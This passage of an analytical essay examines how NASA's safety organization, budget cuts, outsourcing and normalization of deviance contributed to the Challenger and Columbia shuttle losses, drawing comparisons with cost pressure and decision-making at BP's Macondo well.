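6. The following year, the same program decides how much safety work to buy.

This can happen without anyone threatening the engineer or disregarding safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ran the test after the accident, showing that it was possible, and wrote that in a strong safety culture NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to run it themselves. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff sat on the teams that discussed the foam strike but were largely silent.

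The example is hypothetical, and GAO found no actual harm in 1990, which is some evidence against it. But this kind of harm is hard for an auditor to find, because if safety engineers learn not to propose tests that nobody will fund, there are no refusals on file.

### One official, four roles

By 2003 the lines of responsibility had become hard to follow. According to the Board, the shuttle program manager was responsible for the shuttle's safety but had a safety staff of one. The program relied on the safety office at Johnson, where the head of the shuttle division had four roles spanning the center, the program and headquarters. He advised the program manager on safety, and he also organized headquarters' independent review of whether the shuttle was safe to launch, so in effect he was reviewing his own work.

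The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) had already warned about this division. It reported that the shuttle program paid about $13 million a year for the division's 22 civil servants and 120 contractor staff. Yet the division was not giving the program's safety manager the required help in overseeing United Space Alliance, the company that ran most shuttle operations. The arrangement made safety staff dependent on the program for funding, and the program still did not get the service it paid for. Managers at Johnson disputed some of the findings but accepted the recommendations.

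GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found that NASA had created many formal and informal channels for raising safety concerns, and that most of the staff agreed the culture encouraged people to use them. This was real progress since the night before Challenger's launch, but the channels alone did not fund tests or give anyone the power to stop a launch.

In July 2002, six months before Columbia's last launch, a task force studying how NASA might contract out more of the shuttle program found that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. The 14-member task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, suggested requiring "three keys" to certify a shuttle for flight. NASA would hold one, the operating contractor another, and an independent safety organization the third, so any of them could prevent a launch.

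The headquarters safety office already signed the certificate of flight readiness, but it depended on other people's analysis and had little basis for refusing. The holder of a third key would have had the same problem unless they could also investigate. At the flight readiness review for Columbia, nobody discussed the piece of foam that had hit a booster two flights earlier, so a holder who relied on that review would probably have approved the launch. The third key would also have been no use once the shuttle was in orbit. The Board called the proposal imperfect and said that an independent safety function should be able to intervene after launch too.

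### The remedies after Columbia

The Board compared NASA with the Navy's submarine and reactor programs, in which the people who control technical requirements are not responsible for cost or schedule. It recommended going further by creating an independent technical authority on the same principle. This proposal directly addressed most of the limits on a safety engineer.

| Before Columbia | The Board's recommendation |
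|---|---|
| The shuttle program paid for most safety work | Headquarters pays for the authority directly |
| The program could waive technical requirements | Only the authority can grant waivers |
| The program decided whether an event was an anomaly | The authority decides |
| Safety staff depended on the program's analysis | The authority does its own analysis of hazards, trends and risks |
| Safety staff signed off on a process run by the program | The authority verifies launch readiness independently |

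The Board also repeated the 1986 request that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's entire safety organization.

The Board asked NASA only for a detailed plan for these changes before the next launch, followed by annual reports to Congress. It reasoned that the changes themselves would take too long to delay flights until they were finished. Yet it also predicted that the energy that follows an accident would "inevitably dissipate over time," which was a good reason to demand more while the shuttle was still grounded.

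At a 2003 hearing of the House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that NASA was "trumpeting" changes to its safety organization that did not appear to address any of the problems the Board had found. One new body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, predated the Board's report. Its engineers carry out independent technical assessments for NASA's programs, so the agency gained analysis that the shuttle program did not control.

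NASA also set up an outside advisory group, the Return to Flight Task Group, to judge whether it had met the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. In January 2004, the group reported that NASA had still not finished its plan for the technical authority and that the authority was far from ready to evaluate (Return to Flight Task Group, 2004). By June 2005, NASA had established the authority within the office of the Chief Engineer, a post it had restored. The Task Group decided that this met the intent of the Board's management recommendations because engineers outside the program's chain of command would now approve waivers.

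Astronomy reported in *Panel* (2005) that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations. All three were technical: eliminating dangerous debris, hardening the heat shield, and repairing it in orbit. NASA met the organizational recommendation, which required only a plan.

### The seven dissenters

The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) published ten sets of observations by individual members in an annex to its final report. Seven members signed the longest critique, including Dan Crippen, whose name also appears on the recommendation to accept NASA's organizational plan in the slides for the Task Group's *Public Meeting June 2005* (2005). The two positions are compatible, because a plan can satisfy a recommendation while the people who have to carry it out go on working as before.

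Crippen and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, agreed that the improvements to the shuttle and its organization were real, but they saw the same behavior that the Board had criticized. NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, and they wrote that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening." Rank and force of personality often still decided the outcome.

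Three of their examples involve the new safety bodies. In the first, NASA was building more than 20 computer models to estimate how debris would come off the tank and what it would do to the shuttle. Ralph Roe, who led the Engineering and Safety Center, formally asked for a pause so that his engineers could evaluate the models. According to the seven members, the shuttle program ignored the request, although the Center and others later carried out limited reviews.

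The Center had the expertise to question the models, but it had no power to delay decisions until its questions were answered. The consequences were expensive. Early models suggested that the wing panels could survive an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, and NASA modified the external tanks to keep debris impacts below that level. Tests on real panels then showed that they could reliably withstand only much weaker impacts.

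The second example is waivers, which the technical authority was supposed to control. Critics had often told the shuttle program that it had too many. In February 2005, the team responsible for the external tank announced that it would list the gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it would not need waivers for them. Program documents also contained 11 definitions of "waiver," seven of "deviation" and five of "exception." The technical authority's control over waivers meant little if the program could call them something else. At a review that month, a senior program manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly and that the program could get waivers even for safety certification, and nobody at the table objected.

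In the third example, the safeguard that worked was the NASA Administrator's power to overrule any program, rather than one of the new safeguards. Ice on the external tank could break off and damage the shuttle, but program managers had not treated it as potentially critical debris. Crippen and colleagues credited the new Administrator, Michael Griffin, with forcing managers to treat it that way at a technical review shortly after his appointment. He delayed the launch to July 2005 so that engineers could add a heater. The members thought that without him the shuttle might well have flown with the foam problem fixed and the ice problem unacknowledged. NASA could not rely on this safeguard for every such problem, because an Administrator can't attend every technical review.

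The seven members admitted that they had the advantage of hindsight. They wrote before the shuttle flew again, when the authority they were judging was only a few months old, and some of their complaints were as much about cost and paperwork as about danger. But their examples are specific and fit the pattern of 1986, when NASA created a safety body that others were free to disregard.

Under Griffin, NASA soon redesigned the technical authority. The first version had relied on individual engineers across the agency, appointed by the Chief Engineer. In the new version, authority passes from headquarters through the center directors to each center's engineering and safety organizations. This partly answers the objection that independent staff lose touch with the work, since the engineers who hold the authority are close to the work. It also makes the authority depend on the center directors,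 who had stood between headquarters and the safety staff since 1986.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011. It had flown 87 missions safely between Challenger and Columbia, so 22 are too few to show whether the Task Group or its seven critics judged the reforms correctly.

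## Budget cuts, reorganization and outsourcing

NASA's safety staff depended on money from the shuttle program, whose budget shrank in the 1990s. In early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA announced that it would save three to five percent of the shuttle budget every year for five years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the goal reflected a belief that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, and that layers of inspection had made the safety program bloated and costly.

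### Where the savings came from

NASA's budget lost 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, but the shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent over the decade. NASA was also building a space station, and in 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any cost overruns on the station come out of the budget for human spaceflight. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget. In fiscal year 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

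Daniel Goldin, NASA's Administrator from 1992 to 2001, could not easily close field centers because the centers, their contractors and their members of Congress resisted together, so he cut the workforce instead. In 1994 he said of repeated warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety, "I think that's a bunch of crap." He also followed the management theorist W. Edwards Deming, who held that the people doing the work should bear the main responsibility for its quality and that checks and balances could be counterproductive.

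| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| Contractor staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA staff at Johnson | 1,330 | 738 | −45% |
| NASA staff at Marshall | 874 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

NASA's own staff, who were supposed to check the contractors, shrank faster than the contractors did.

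The first cuts reduced Shuttle operating costs by 21 percent from 1991 to 1994. But in early 1995 the program's projected needs for the next five years were still $2.5 billion more than the White House was likely to approve. A NASA review concluded that the program could lose another 5,900 people without compromising safety, and NASA made those cuts in fiscal years 1996 and 1997.

### The Kraft Report

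In November 1994 Goldin asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of Johnson Space Center, to find ways to run the shuttle for much less money. Kraft's six-member team included former executives of Rockwell and Thiokol, two of the shuttle's main contractors. NASA published the team's findings in early 1995 as the *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team*, which became known as the Kraft Report.

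The team called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that was about as safe as the technology of the time allowed. It concluded that NASA could freeze the shuttle's design, give daily operations to a single contractor and greatly reduce its own oversight.

The team also thought that the post-Challenger reforms had partly backfired. As many as 4,000 people worked on safety, reliability and quality, at a cost of more than $350 million. The team wrote that managers had become afraid to make any decision involving risk, and that a "safety shield" had grown up around them. It thought so much checking might make the shuttle less safe, because individuals felt less responsible for their own work. The team also predicted that its critics would hide behind the safety shield, which made it awkward to raise an honest objection.

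The main evidence that the shuttle was mature was its record of more than 65 successful flights. Just over 40 of those came after Challenger, too few to rule out a high risk of disaster. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent. At 98 percent, NASA would have had an even chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied in May 1995 that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps," but NASA's leaders followed Kraft's advice.

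José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton on August 25, 1995, that NASA's cuts were the biggest threat to shuttle crews since the Challenger disaster. NASA had long used two engineering teams at Kennedy, one from the contractor and one from the government, to check each other's work. Garcia admitted this was expensive but considered it the most important reason for the shuttle's success.

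Garcia and Kraft disagreed about whether a second check helps. If each team catches 95 percent of serious errors and the two teams work independently, 1 error in 400 gets past both, compared with 1 in 20 for a single team. Kraft worried that people get careless when they know someone else will check. But each team's catch rate would have to drop below about 78 percent before two careless teams did worse than one careful team.

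These numbers are invented, and real teams are never fully independent. Two teams that share a mistaken belief will miss the same error. But the Kraft team's argument holds only if there is a lot of carelessness, so Garcia's position is stronger for errors an inspector can see.

### Control returns to Johnson

In February 1996 Goldin made Johnson Space Center the lead center for the shuttle, a role it had held before Challenger. He thought headquarters should set strategy and the field centers should run programs. The move reversed one of the main organizational reforms of 1986.

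Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, argued that the change would restore the flawed structure that had existed before the Challenger accident. "It is a safety issue," he said. Goldin heard his case several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned. O'Connor did not oppose every saving. A year earlier, he had briefed Goldin on the review that found 5,900 more jobs to cut.

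O'Connor pointed out that NASA had run the program from headquarters for ten years without a mishap. Kraft had used the same kind of evidence, which is equally weak, to reach the opposite conclusion. O'Connor had a better argument in the Rogers Commission's finding about project managers' loyalty to their own centers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that making Johnson the lead center had revived some of the old rivalries and communication problems.

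In 2002 Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, moved shuttle management back to headquarters, and O'Connor returned to NASA as its head of safety. But headquarters had only 12 civil servants working on the shuttle, a tenth of the number in 1993.

### The Space Flight Operations Contract

When NASA began considering a single prime contractor in 1994, it was managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 companies. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two largest operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance. NASA chose it in November 1995 without a competing bidder, and the two signed the Space Flight Operations Contract on October 1, 1996.

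Under the older contracts, NASA had paid each company's costs plus a negotiated profit, which gave the companies little reason to save. The new contract worked differently:

1. United Space Alliance had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee.
2. Its fee then depended on measures such as safety, launching on time and landing successfully.
3. If it reduced costs, NASA kept 65 percent of the savings and the company kept 35 percent.

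A company that found a way to save $10 million would therefore keep $3.5 million of it. The gates were a sensible attempt to counter that incentive, but the company could be penalized only for failures that somebody noticed. Dropping a vital inspection saves as much money as dropping a useless one, and on most flights nothing goes wrong in either case.

NASA's role changed from "oversight," in which government employees inspected much of the work themselves, to "insight," in which they mostly audited and monitored the contractor. NASA still owned the shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch.

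The Kraft team had complained that NASA was turning into an agency of contract managers with less and less technical skill. It hoped that giving up routine operations would free NASA's engineers to develop new technology. But engineers who stop working on the shuttle also lose some of the knowledge they need to judge a contractor's work, and the Board's account suggests that this loss was hard to reverse. By 2001 the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, thought NASA was unlikely ever to take back the responsibilities it had handed over, and he proposed transferring more of them to contractors, along with 700 to 900 NASA employees.

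The contract also saved less than its supporters had promised. In 1996 they predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but by one estimate it saved a little more than $1 billion in total over its first six years.

### Fewer inspections

After the contract began, Kennedy cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 percent, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003). Marshall cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Contractor inspections there also fell, from 821,000 to 461,000.

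Cutting inspections can be reasonable. NASA used risk analysis to decide which ones to keep, and it still inspected nearly every task that involved the most critical parts. But almost everyone the Board interviewed at Kennedy said that the remaining inspections were inadequate and that adding new ones was difficult. For two years before Columbia's last launch, staff asked for a final review of the main engines before installation, and managers kept refusing because they didn't have enough people. The Board also found records of parts labeled "ground test only" that had flown on the shuttle.

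The inspectors who remained rejected the work in only 20 of 141,127 inspections from October 2000 through March 2003, or about 1 in 7,000. The Board did not believe this figure. Witnesses said that managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, and a fault fixed that way left no record, so NASA could not use its rejection rate to tell whether it had cut too many inspections.

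### The case for the cuts

The old system did contain waste. The Kraft team found that workers replaced about 150 pieces of hardware on an orbiter between flights, although a typical flight had only about 10 anomalies, most of them minor. Workers routinely retested equipment that had just worked perfectly, and these ground tests used up much of its working life. Several groups of contractors did overlapping engineering analysis. NASA had already cut the labor needed to prepare an orbiter from about 1,000,000 hours to 750,000 in five years, without an accident.

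The comparison between 150 replacements and 10 anomalies proves less than it seems to, because replacing parts early can keep anomalies rare. The overlap between contractors is harder to defend. Keeping useless checks also takes time from people who could be looking for real hazards.

Outside reviewers were reassuring at first. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had made its early cuts mainly through efficiencies that did not significantly affect what the program could do. Another analysis that year called the cuts a "healthy tightening up." The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1995) listed no safety "show stoppers" for the year ending in January 1995, a few months before the same panel attacked the Kraft Report. In 1996, GAO found that most staff felt encouraged to raise safety concerns.

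This is good evidence that the early cuts were reasonable, but most of it predates the deepest ones. The shuttle workforce fell from 25,346 in 1995 to 19,476 in 1997. Later reviewers were much more worried. After two close calls on a single flight in July 1999, Goldin set up an independent team under Harry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center. In March 2000 the team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding NASA's risk management. In some important technical areas, NASA had only one person with the necessary skills. The team wanted NASA's safety organization to become an independent oversight body again, not just a "safety auditor."

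Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, had also threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially the cuts to safety staff. By early 2000 NASA's leaders agreed the cuts had gone too far. They stopped the downsizing ahead of schedule and promised to hire several hundred people at the human spaceflight centers.

The recovery was much smaller than the cuts. The shuttle workforce was slightly smaller in 2002 than in 2000. NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion over five years on shuttle upgrades, but a year later it cut that to $1.220 billion, mainly because operating costs had risen while the shuttle's budget had not. NASA had noticed the problem three years before it lost Columbia but still did not have the money to fix it.

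### Did the cuts cause the loss of Columbia?

The Board found "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safe operations, but it concluded that by 2003 the program was operating too close to too many margins.

The evidence linking these changes directly to the loss of Columbia is weak. The Board described the problems with inspections as unrelated to the accident, and it found no evidence that merging contracts under one company had by itself made the shuttle technically riskier. The external tank, which shed the foam, was never part of the merger because Marshall and its contractors successfully resisted NASA's plan to transfer the tank contract to United Space Alliance. Garcia's second team of engineers would probably not have helped if both teams had regarded foam damage as a maintenance problem. And NASA lost Challenger before it made any of these cuts.

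An indirect link is more plausible, because the cuts left fewer people to investigate a warning and less money for tests that nobody had required. The Board also found that the contract had complicated the program's structure and created barriers to communication. Nobody can measure how much this mattered, because there was no second shuttle program that kept its staff to compare it with. NASA removed several safeguards and later regretted it, but the record does not show that keeping any one of them would have saved Columbia.

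### Cost pressure and reorganization at BP

BP's safety reforms had barely reached its Gulf of Mexico drilling by 2010, so cost pressure there had little reform to undo.

BP made "every dollar counts" a priority in 2008, when demand for oil fell, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). John Guide, who led drilling operations at the Macondo well from shore, wrote in a self-evaluation that daily operational decisions now took cost into account. BP told its engineers to aim for the "technical limit," the time a well would take if everything went perfectly. The rig had a database of the fastest time for every task, and staff compared each day's work with it. BP's list of risks for the well covered their effects on time and cost, but not on safety.

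Macondo was doing badly by these standards. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig. It had planned to spend $96 million on the well and had spent more than $142 million by the blowout. The well was at least 38 days late and was in the worst tenth of comparable wells for both speed and cost.

At the beginning of April 2010, with the well nearly finished, BP reorganized the unit. Until then, a well's engineers and operations staff had reported to the same manager. Afterward, they had separate chains of command, and the lowest-ranking manager over both was the head of drilling for the entire Gulf. The leader of the engineering team became Guide's boss, and Gregg Walz, who had not worked on Macondo before March, took over the engineering team.

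On April 17, three days before the blowout, Guide complained to his new boss that the engineering leadership was "driving chaos" and asked, "What is my authority?" His boss replied that he didn't think anything had changed.

On paper, BP's new structure somewhat resembled the one the Columbia investigators had recommended for NASA, in that its engineers did not answer to the people running the operation. But the investigators had wanted the engineering authority to have clearly defined powers, such as sole control over waivers. BP separated its engineers from operations partway through drilling a difficult well and left people unsure who had the final say. The National Commission's lawyers did not judge whether the new structure was better or worse than the old one, but they concluded that the way BP handled authority had created confusion.

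The lawyers also listed nine decisions that made the blowout more likely. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. For example, when the team considered using more devices to center the pipe in the well, Guide objected that they would take ten hours to install. The lawyers called it a "reasonable inference" that the delays and overspending had influenced the team, whether or not its members realized it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes BP's corporate policies as focused on production and personal safety.

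BP's staff disagreed. Almost all said that cost and time had not been an issue and that they had felt no more pressure than usual. Guide also objected because the extra devices might get stuck in the well. In its code of conduct, BP told employees to stop work if they had a safety concern and promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who did.

The staff had obvious reasons to deny feeling rushed. But the lawyers compiled the list of nine decisions after the blowout by looking for choices that had increased the risk, so it can't show how often the same team spent extra time or money to make the well safer. It is still reasonable to infer that cost mattered, but nobody has shown that the 2010 overruns made the team behave differently than it would have on a cheaper well.

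The pressure may have been normal. Steve Lewis, a drilling expert, told the National Commission that pressure to make progress is part of the business, and that managers have to counter it consciously. BP's strongest check on this pressure was a rigorous outside review of each well's design, but it applied only before drilling began. After that, it was mostly up to the team running the well whether to do a formal risk analysis. Almost every decision that the Commission's lawyers linked to the blowout came after drilling had begun.

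## Schedule pressure and the acceptance of known defects

Budget cuts left NASA with fewer people to investigate warnings. Over many flights, its managers had also decided that one warning, foam falling off the external tank, did not need much investigation. Foam had been falling off since the first shuttle flight in 1981, 22 years before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing.

### How a defect becomes normal

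Diane Vaughan worked out the idea of normalization of deviance while studying the decision to launch Challenger. She later joined the staff of the Columbia investigation and found the same sequence in NASA's decisions about foam. As Vaughan describes it in *NASA Cultures*, it runs roughly like this:

1. A part does something that its design does not allow.
2. Engineers examine the damage, see that the vehicle survived, and calculate that it could survive somewhat more.
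3. Managers accept the problem or order a small fix, and the vehicle flies again.
4. When the problem recurs, it is within past experience, so people take it as a sign that the part is behaving as predicted.
5. Managers lower the problem's official category, and it gets less attention and money.
6. A larger failure occurs, and people compare it with the last one instead of with the original design.

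An organization can come to accept a known defect without anyone breaking a rule, and the evidence at each step is confusing. A shuttle flight with damage was often followed by several without it, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Every flight also had anomalies of some kind, so one more did not stand out.

### Foam from 1981 to 2002

NASA had designed the tank to shed no debris. It therefore required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped one foot. Debris on the first flight damaged the heat shield so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen.

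The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramps, two foam wedges over the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. Only the left ramp is known to have lost foam, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced every known case.

| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly, and closed it after repairing the orbiter's tiles |
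| January 1990 | Part of a larger patch of missing foam | Logged an anomaly, and closed it after making vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Logged two anomalies; one office called the damage an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
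| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action" instead of logging an anomaly |
| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Logged an anomaly |

Cameras took usable pictures of the left ramp on 72 of the shuttle's 113 flights, and the ramp lost foam on seven of those 72, or about 10 percent. Columbia flew five of the seven, and the Board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. It then realized that Columbia had simply carried a camera pointed at the tank on more flights than the other orbiters.

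When NASA logged an in-flight anomaly, a specific organization within the agency had to fix the problem or prove that it was harmless before the next launch. But in 1983 NASA closed a foam anomaly by repairing the tiles, without addressing why the foam had come off. In early 1992, for the first time, it launched a shuttle before closing a foam anomaly from the previous flight.

On that flight, something gouged a panel on the front edge of the right wing, the same type of panel that later failed on Columbia. NASA said the cause was "most likely orbital debris." Laboratory tests found bits of steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel, but nobody established where they came from. The safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch.

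By 1993 NASA was describing foam damage as "in-family," meaning that it had seen, analyzed and understood the problem before. NASA had introduced this label after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention. The label achieved that, but it also drew attention away from familiar problems. This made foam damage easier to ignore, even though NASA had never understood why the foam came off.

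Managers did not keep two other official terms distinct. An "accepted risk" was a real threat that NASA could not fully eliminate and chose to tolerate. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. Managers used both terms for foam, sometimes for the same event.

NASA had been more alert soon after Challenger. In December 1988, on the second flight after the accident, debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and one missing tile, and its commander told the Board that the heat might have burned through if there had not happened to be a thick aluminum plate under that spot. When foam hit Columbia 14 years later, managers did not ask the crew to inspect the wing and declined to request pictures of it from elsewhere. Columbia had no robotic arm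 on that flight, so an inspection would have been harder, but the change in attitude is still one of the clearest signs that the safety reforms had faded.

### The October 2002 strike

On October 7, 2002, a piece of the left ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters and tore a hole about four inches wide in the booster's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Program managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The answer was due on December 5, after the next shuttle launch, which was planned for November 10. Managers then moved the due date to after Columbia's planned return.

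The lower category is also why nobody discussed this strike at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight. Program rules required discussion of open anomalies but not of open actions.

Managers did discuss it on October 31, at the review for the November flight. The tank project's manager argued that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the chance of losing foam was the same as before. The design had in fact changed, the workers' experience had no bearing on whether foam would fall off again, and an unchanged chance of losing foam was not reassuring if it had always been high.

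The headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. It had counted only the flights since the previous loss it knew of, and it had included the right ramp, which had never shed any foam. Its estimate implied a 2 percent chance that at least one of the next two flights would lose ramp foam. NASA knew of four losses by then, and a later count found usable pictures from 71 flights up to that point. That rate implied an 11 percent chance, or 16 percent with the two losses that NASA had missed.

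The head of safety questioned the tank project's reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam an accepted risk rather than say it was not a safety issue. This was more honest, but NASA still did not change the tank. The Board found that NASA had a process for updating a hazard analysis after a design change, but not after a problem in flight.

### February 19, 2004

The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule in 2001, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The main milestone was a shuttle launch planned for February 19, 2004, to carry up a section of the station called Node 2. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA first approved it.

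Delays then used up the slack in the schedule. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and program managers briefed the Administrator every month on how many days of margin remained. They arranged for staff to work through the winter holidays and for a third shift to start in 2003. By December they still expected to be one to two months late.

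Columbia's last flight was a science mission, but the deadline affected it too. NASA planned to modify Columbia as soon as it landed so it could fly to the station that autumn. If NASA had delayed the November flight past early December to study the foam, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and the February date would have been delayed.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended the October 31 review. Five days after the foam strike on Columbia, she wrote to the shuttle program manager that the rationale they had accepted at the review "was lousy then and still is." She was worried mainly about the next launch, because two of the last three flights had lost ramp foam and NASA might have to solve the problem before flying again.

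Senior NASA managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the deadline had not created undue pressure, but many employees said it had, and the Board believed the employees. The Board wrote in one passage that the pressure "unquestionably affected Columbia," but its formal finding was only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions. The formal finding is better supported, because NASA had grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002 over cracks in the engines' fuel lines, even though this delayed launches by weeks. NASA still dealt with a hazard it took seriously, but the deadline made it less willing to reconsider one it had already classified as minor.

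### Proving danger instead of safety

Once managers accept a problem as normal, anyone who wants to stop work because of it needs new evidence. The Rogers Commission had criticized NASA for making Thiokol prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. The engineers who studied the foam strike on Columbia faced a similar demand. They wanted pictures to find out whether the wing was damaged, but managers wanted evidence of a serious problem before they would request the pictures.

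The Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) discusses this reversal under the heading "Proving a Negative." It also suggests groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts, as another explanation of both accidents.

### What the O-rings had in common with foam

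The O-ring decisions followed nearly the same path. Erosion first occurred on the second shuttle flight, and engineers calculated that the seals could tolerate more. One manager told investigators that "we were just eroding rubber O-rings." NASA at first listed the joint among the parts whose failure would destroy the vehicle, then moved it to a category for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, it marked the problem closed in its reporting system.

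The two problems also produced similar late warnings. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past a primary O-ring to the secondary one. Engineers wanted data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because the secondary ring had held and such cold seemed unlikely to recur. After the October 2002 foam strike, NASA ran no tests of what ramp foam would do if it hit the front edge of a wing.

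Before Challenger, booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar series of memos about foam. Vaughan suggests this was because NASA had expected tile damage from the start and had set aside money to repair it, so foam looked like a maintenance cost even on the first flight.

After Challenger, NASA worked hard to make sure managers heard engineers' concerns. This could not help much before Columbia's launch, because hardly any engineers were worried. NASA needed someone whose job was to reopen old decisions that no longer bothered anyone.

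### Time saved at Macondo

The Macondo well was BP's first on that lease, so its team in the Gulf had no comparable history with it. But according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, each of the nine risky decisions mentioned earlier had a less risky alternative.

| Decision | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more pipe-centering devices of the preferred type | Yes | BP on shore |
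| Not waiting for cement stability results, or not redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP |
| Not running the test that evaluates cement in place | Yes | BP on shore |
| Pumping leftover leak-plugging material into the well, which avoided having to dispose of it separately | Yes | BP on shore |
| Removing mud from the pipe up to the rig before setting a second cement plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
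| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval |
| Not installing extra barriers in the well | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating further after the strange pressure test | Yes | BP on the rig, perhaps Transocean |
| Bypassing the tanks that measured returning fluid, and doing other jobs at the same time | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP |

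John Guide's refusal of extra centering devices shows how hard it is to identify a motive. BP's supplier had only six of the preferred type in stock. Gregg Walz ordered 15 of another type by helicopter, but they had separate collars that could slip or catch on the way down. This gave Guide a technical reason to refuse them as well as a time-saving one. One BP engineer wrote to another that they would "probably be fine" without the extra devices and that Guide was right about the balance of risk and reward, but the e-mails don't show which reason mattered more to Guide.

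The Commission found that BP had no formal system for checking that a quicker option was equally safe. It said it could not determine whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper.

Macondo is a weaker example of normalization of deviance than either shuttle accident, because there was hardly any standard to deviate from in the crucial pressure test. Neither the regulator nor BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting it. But as with the shuttles, people assumed safety when they should have required proof of it. The Commission concluded that the crew and BP's representatives started by assuming the well was sealed, and kept testing and looking for explanations until they convinced themselves that it was.

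### Did they know they were gambling?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared flying the shuttle with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators disagreed, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, while NASA's managers looked at one launch at a time and sincerely thought that each was safe. This is Vaughan's view, and she wrote most of the chapter that says so, so their agreement is not independent support for her theory.

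Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan blamed culture too much and power too little. His criticism applies strongly to the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see a launch in such cold as normal. They opposed it, and managers overruled them. Normalization explains why the engineers had so little data and why their objection surprised NASA, but managers still chose to go ahead after hearing the warning.

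The foam case fits Vaughan's account better. Ham's e-mail shows that a manager could recognize a bad argument without challenging it at the time. But she seems to have been worried about the schedule, and nothing suggests that she accepted what she believed was a danger to the crew.

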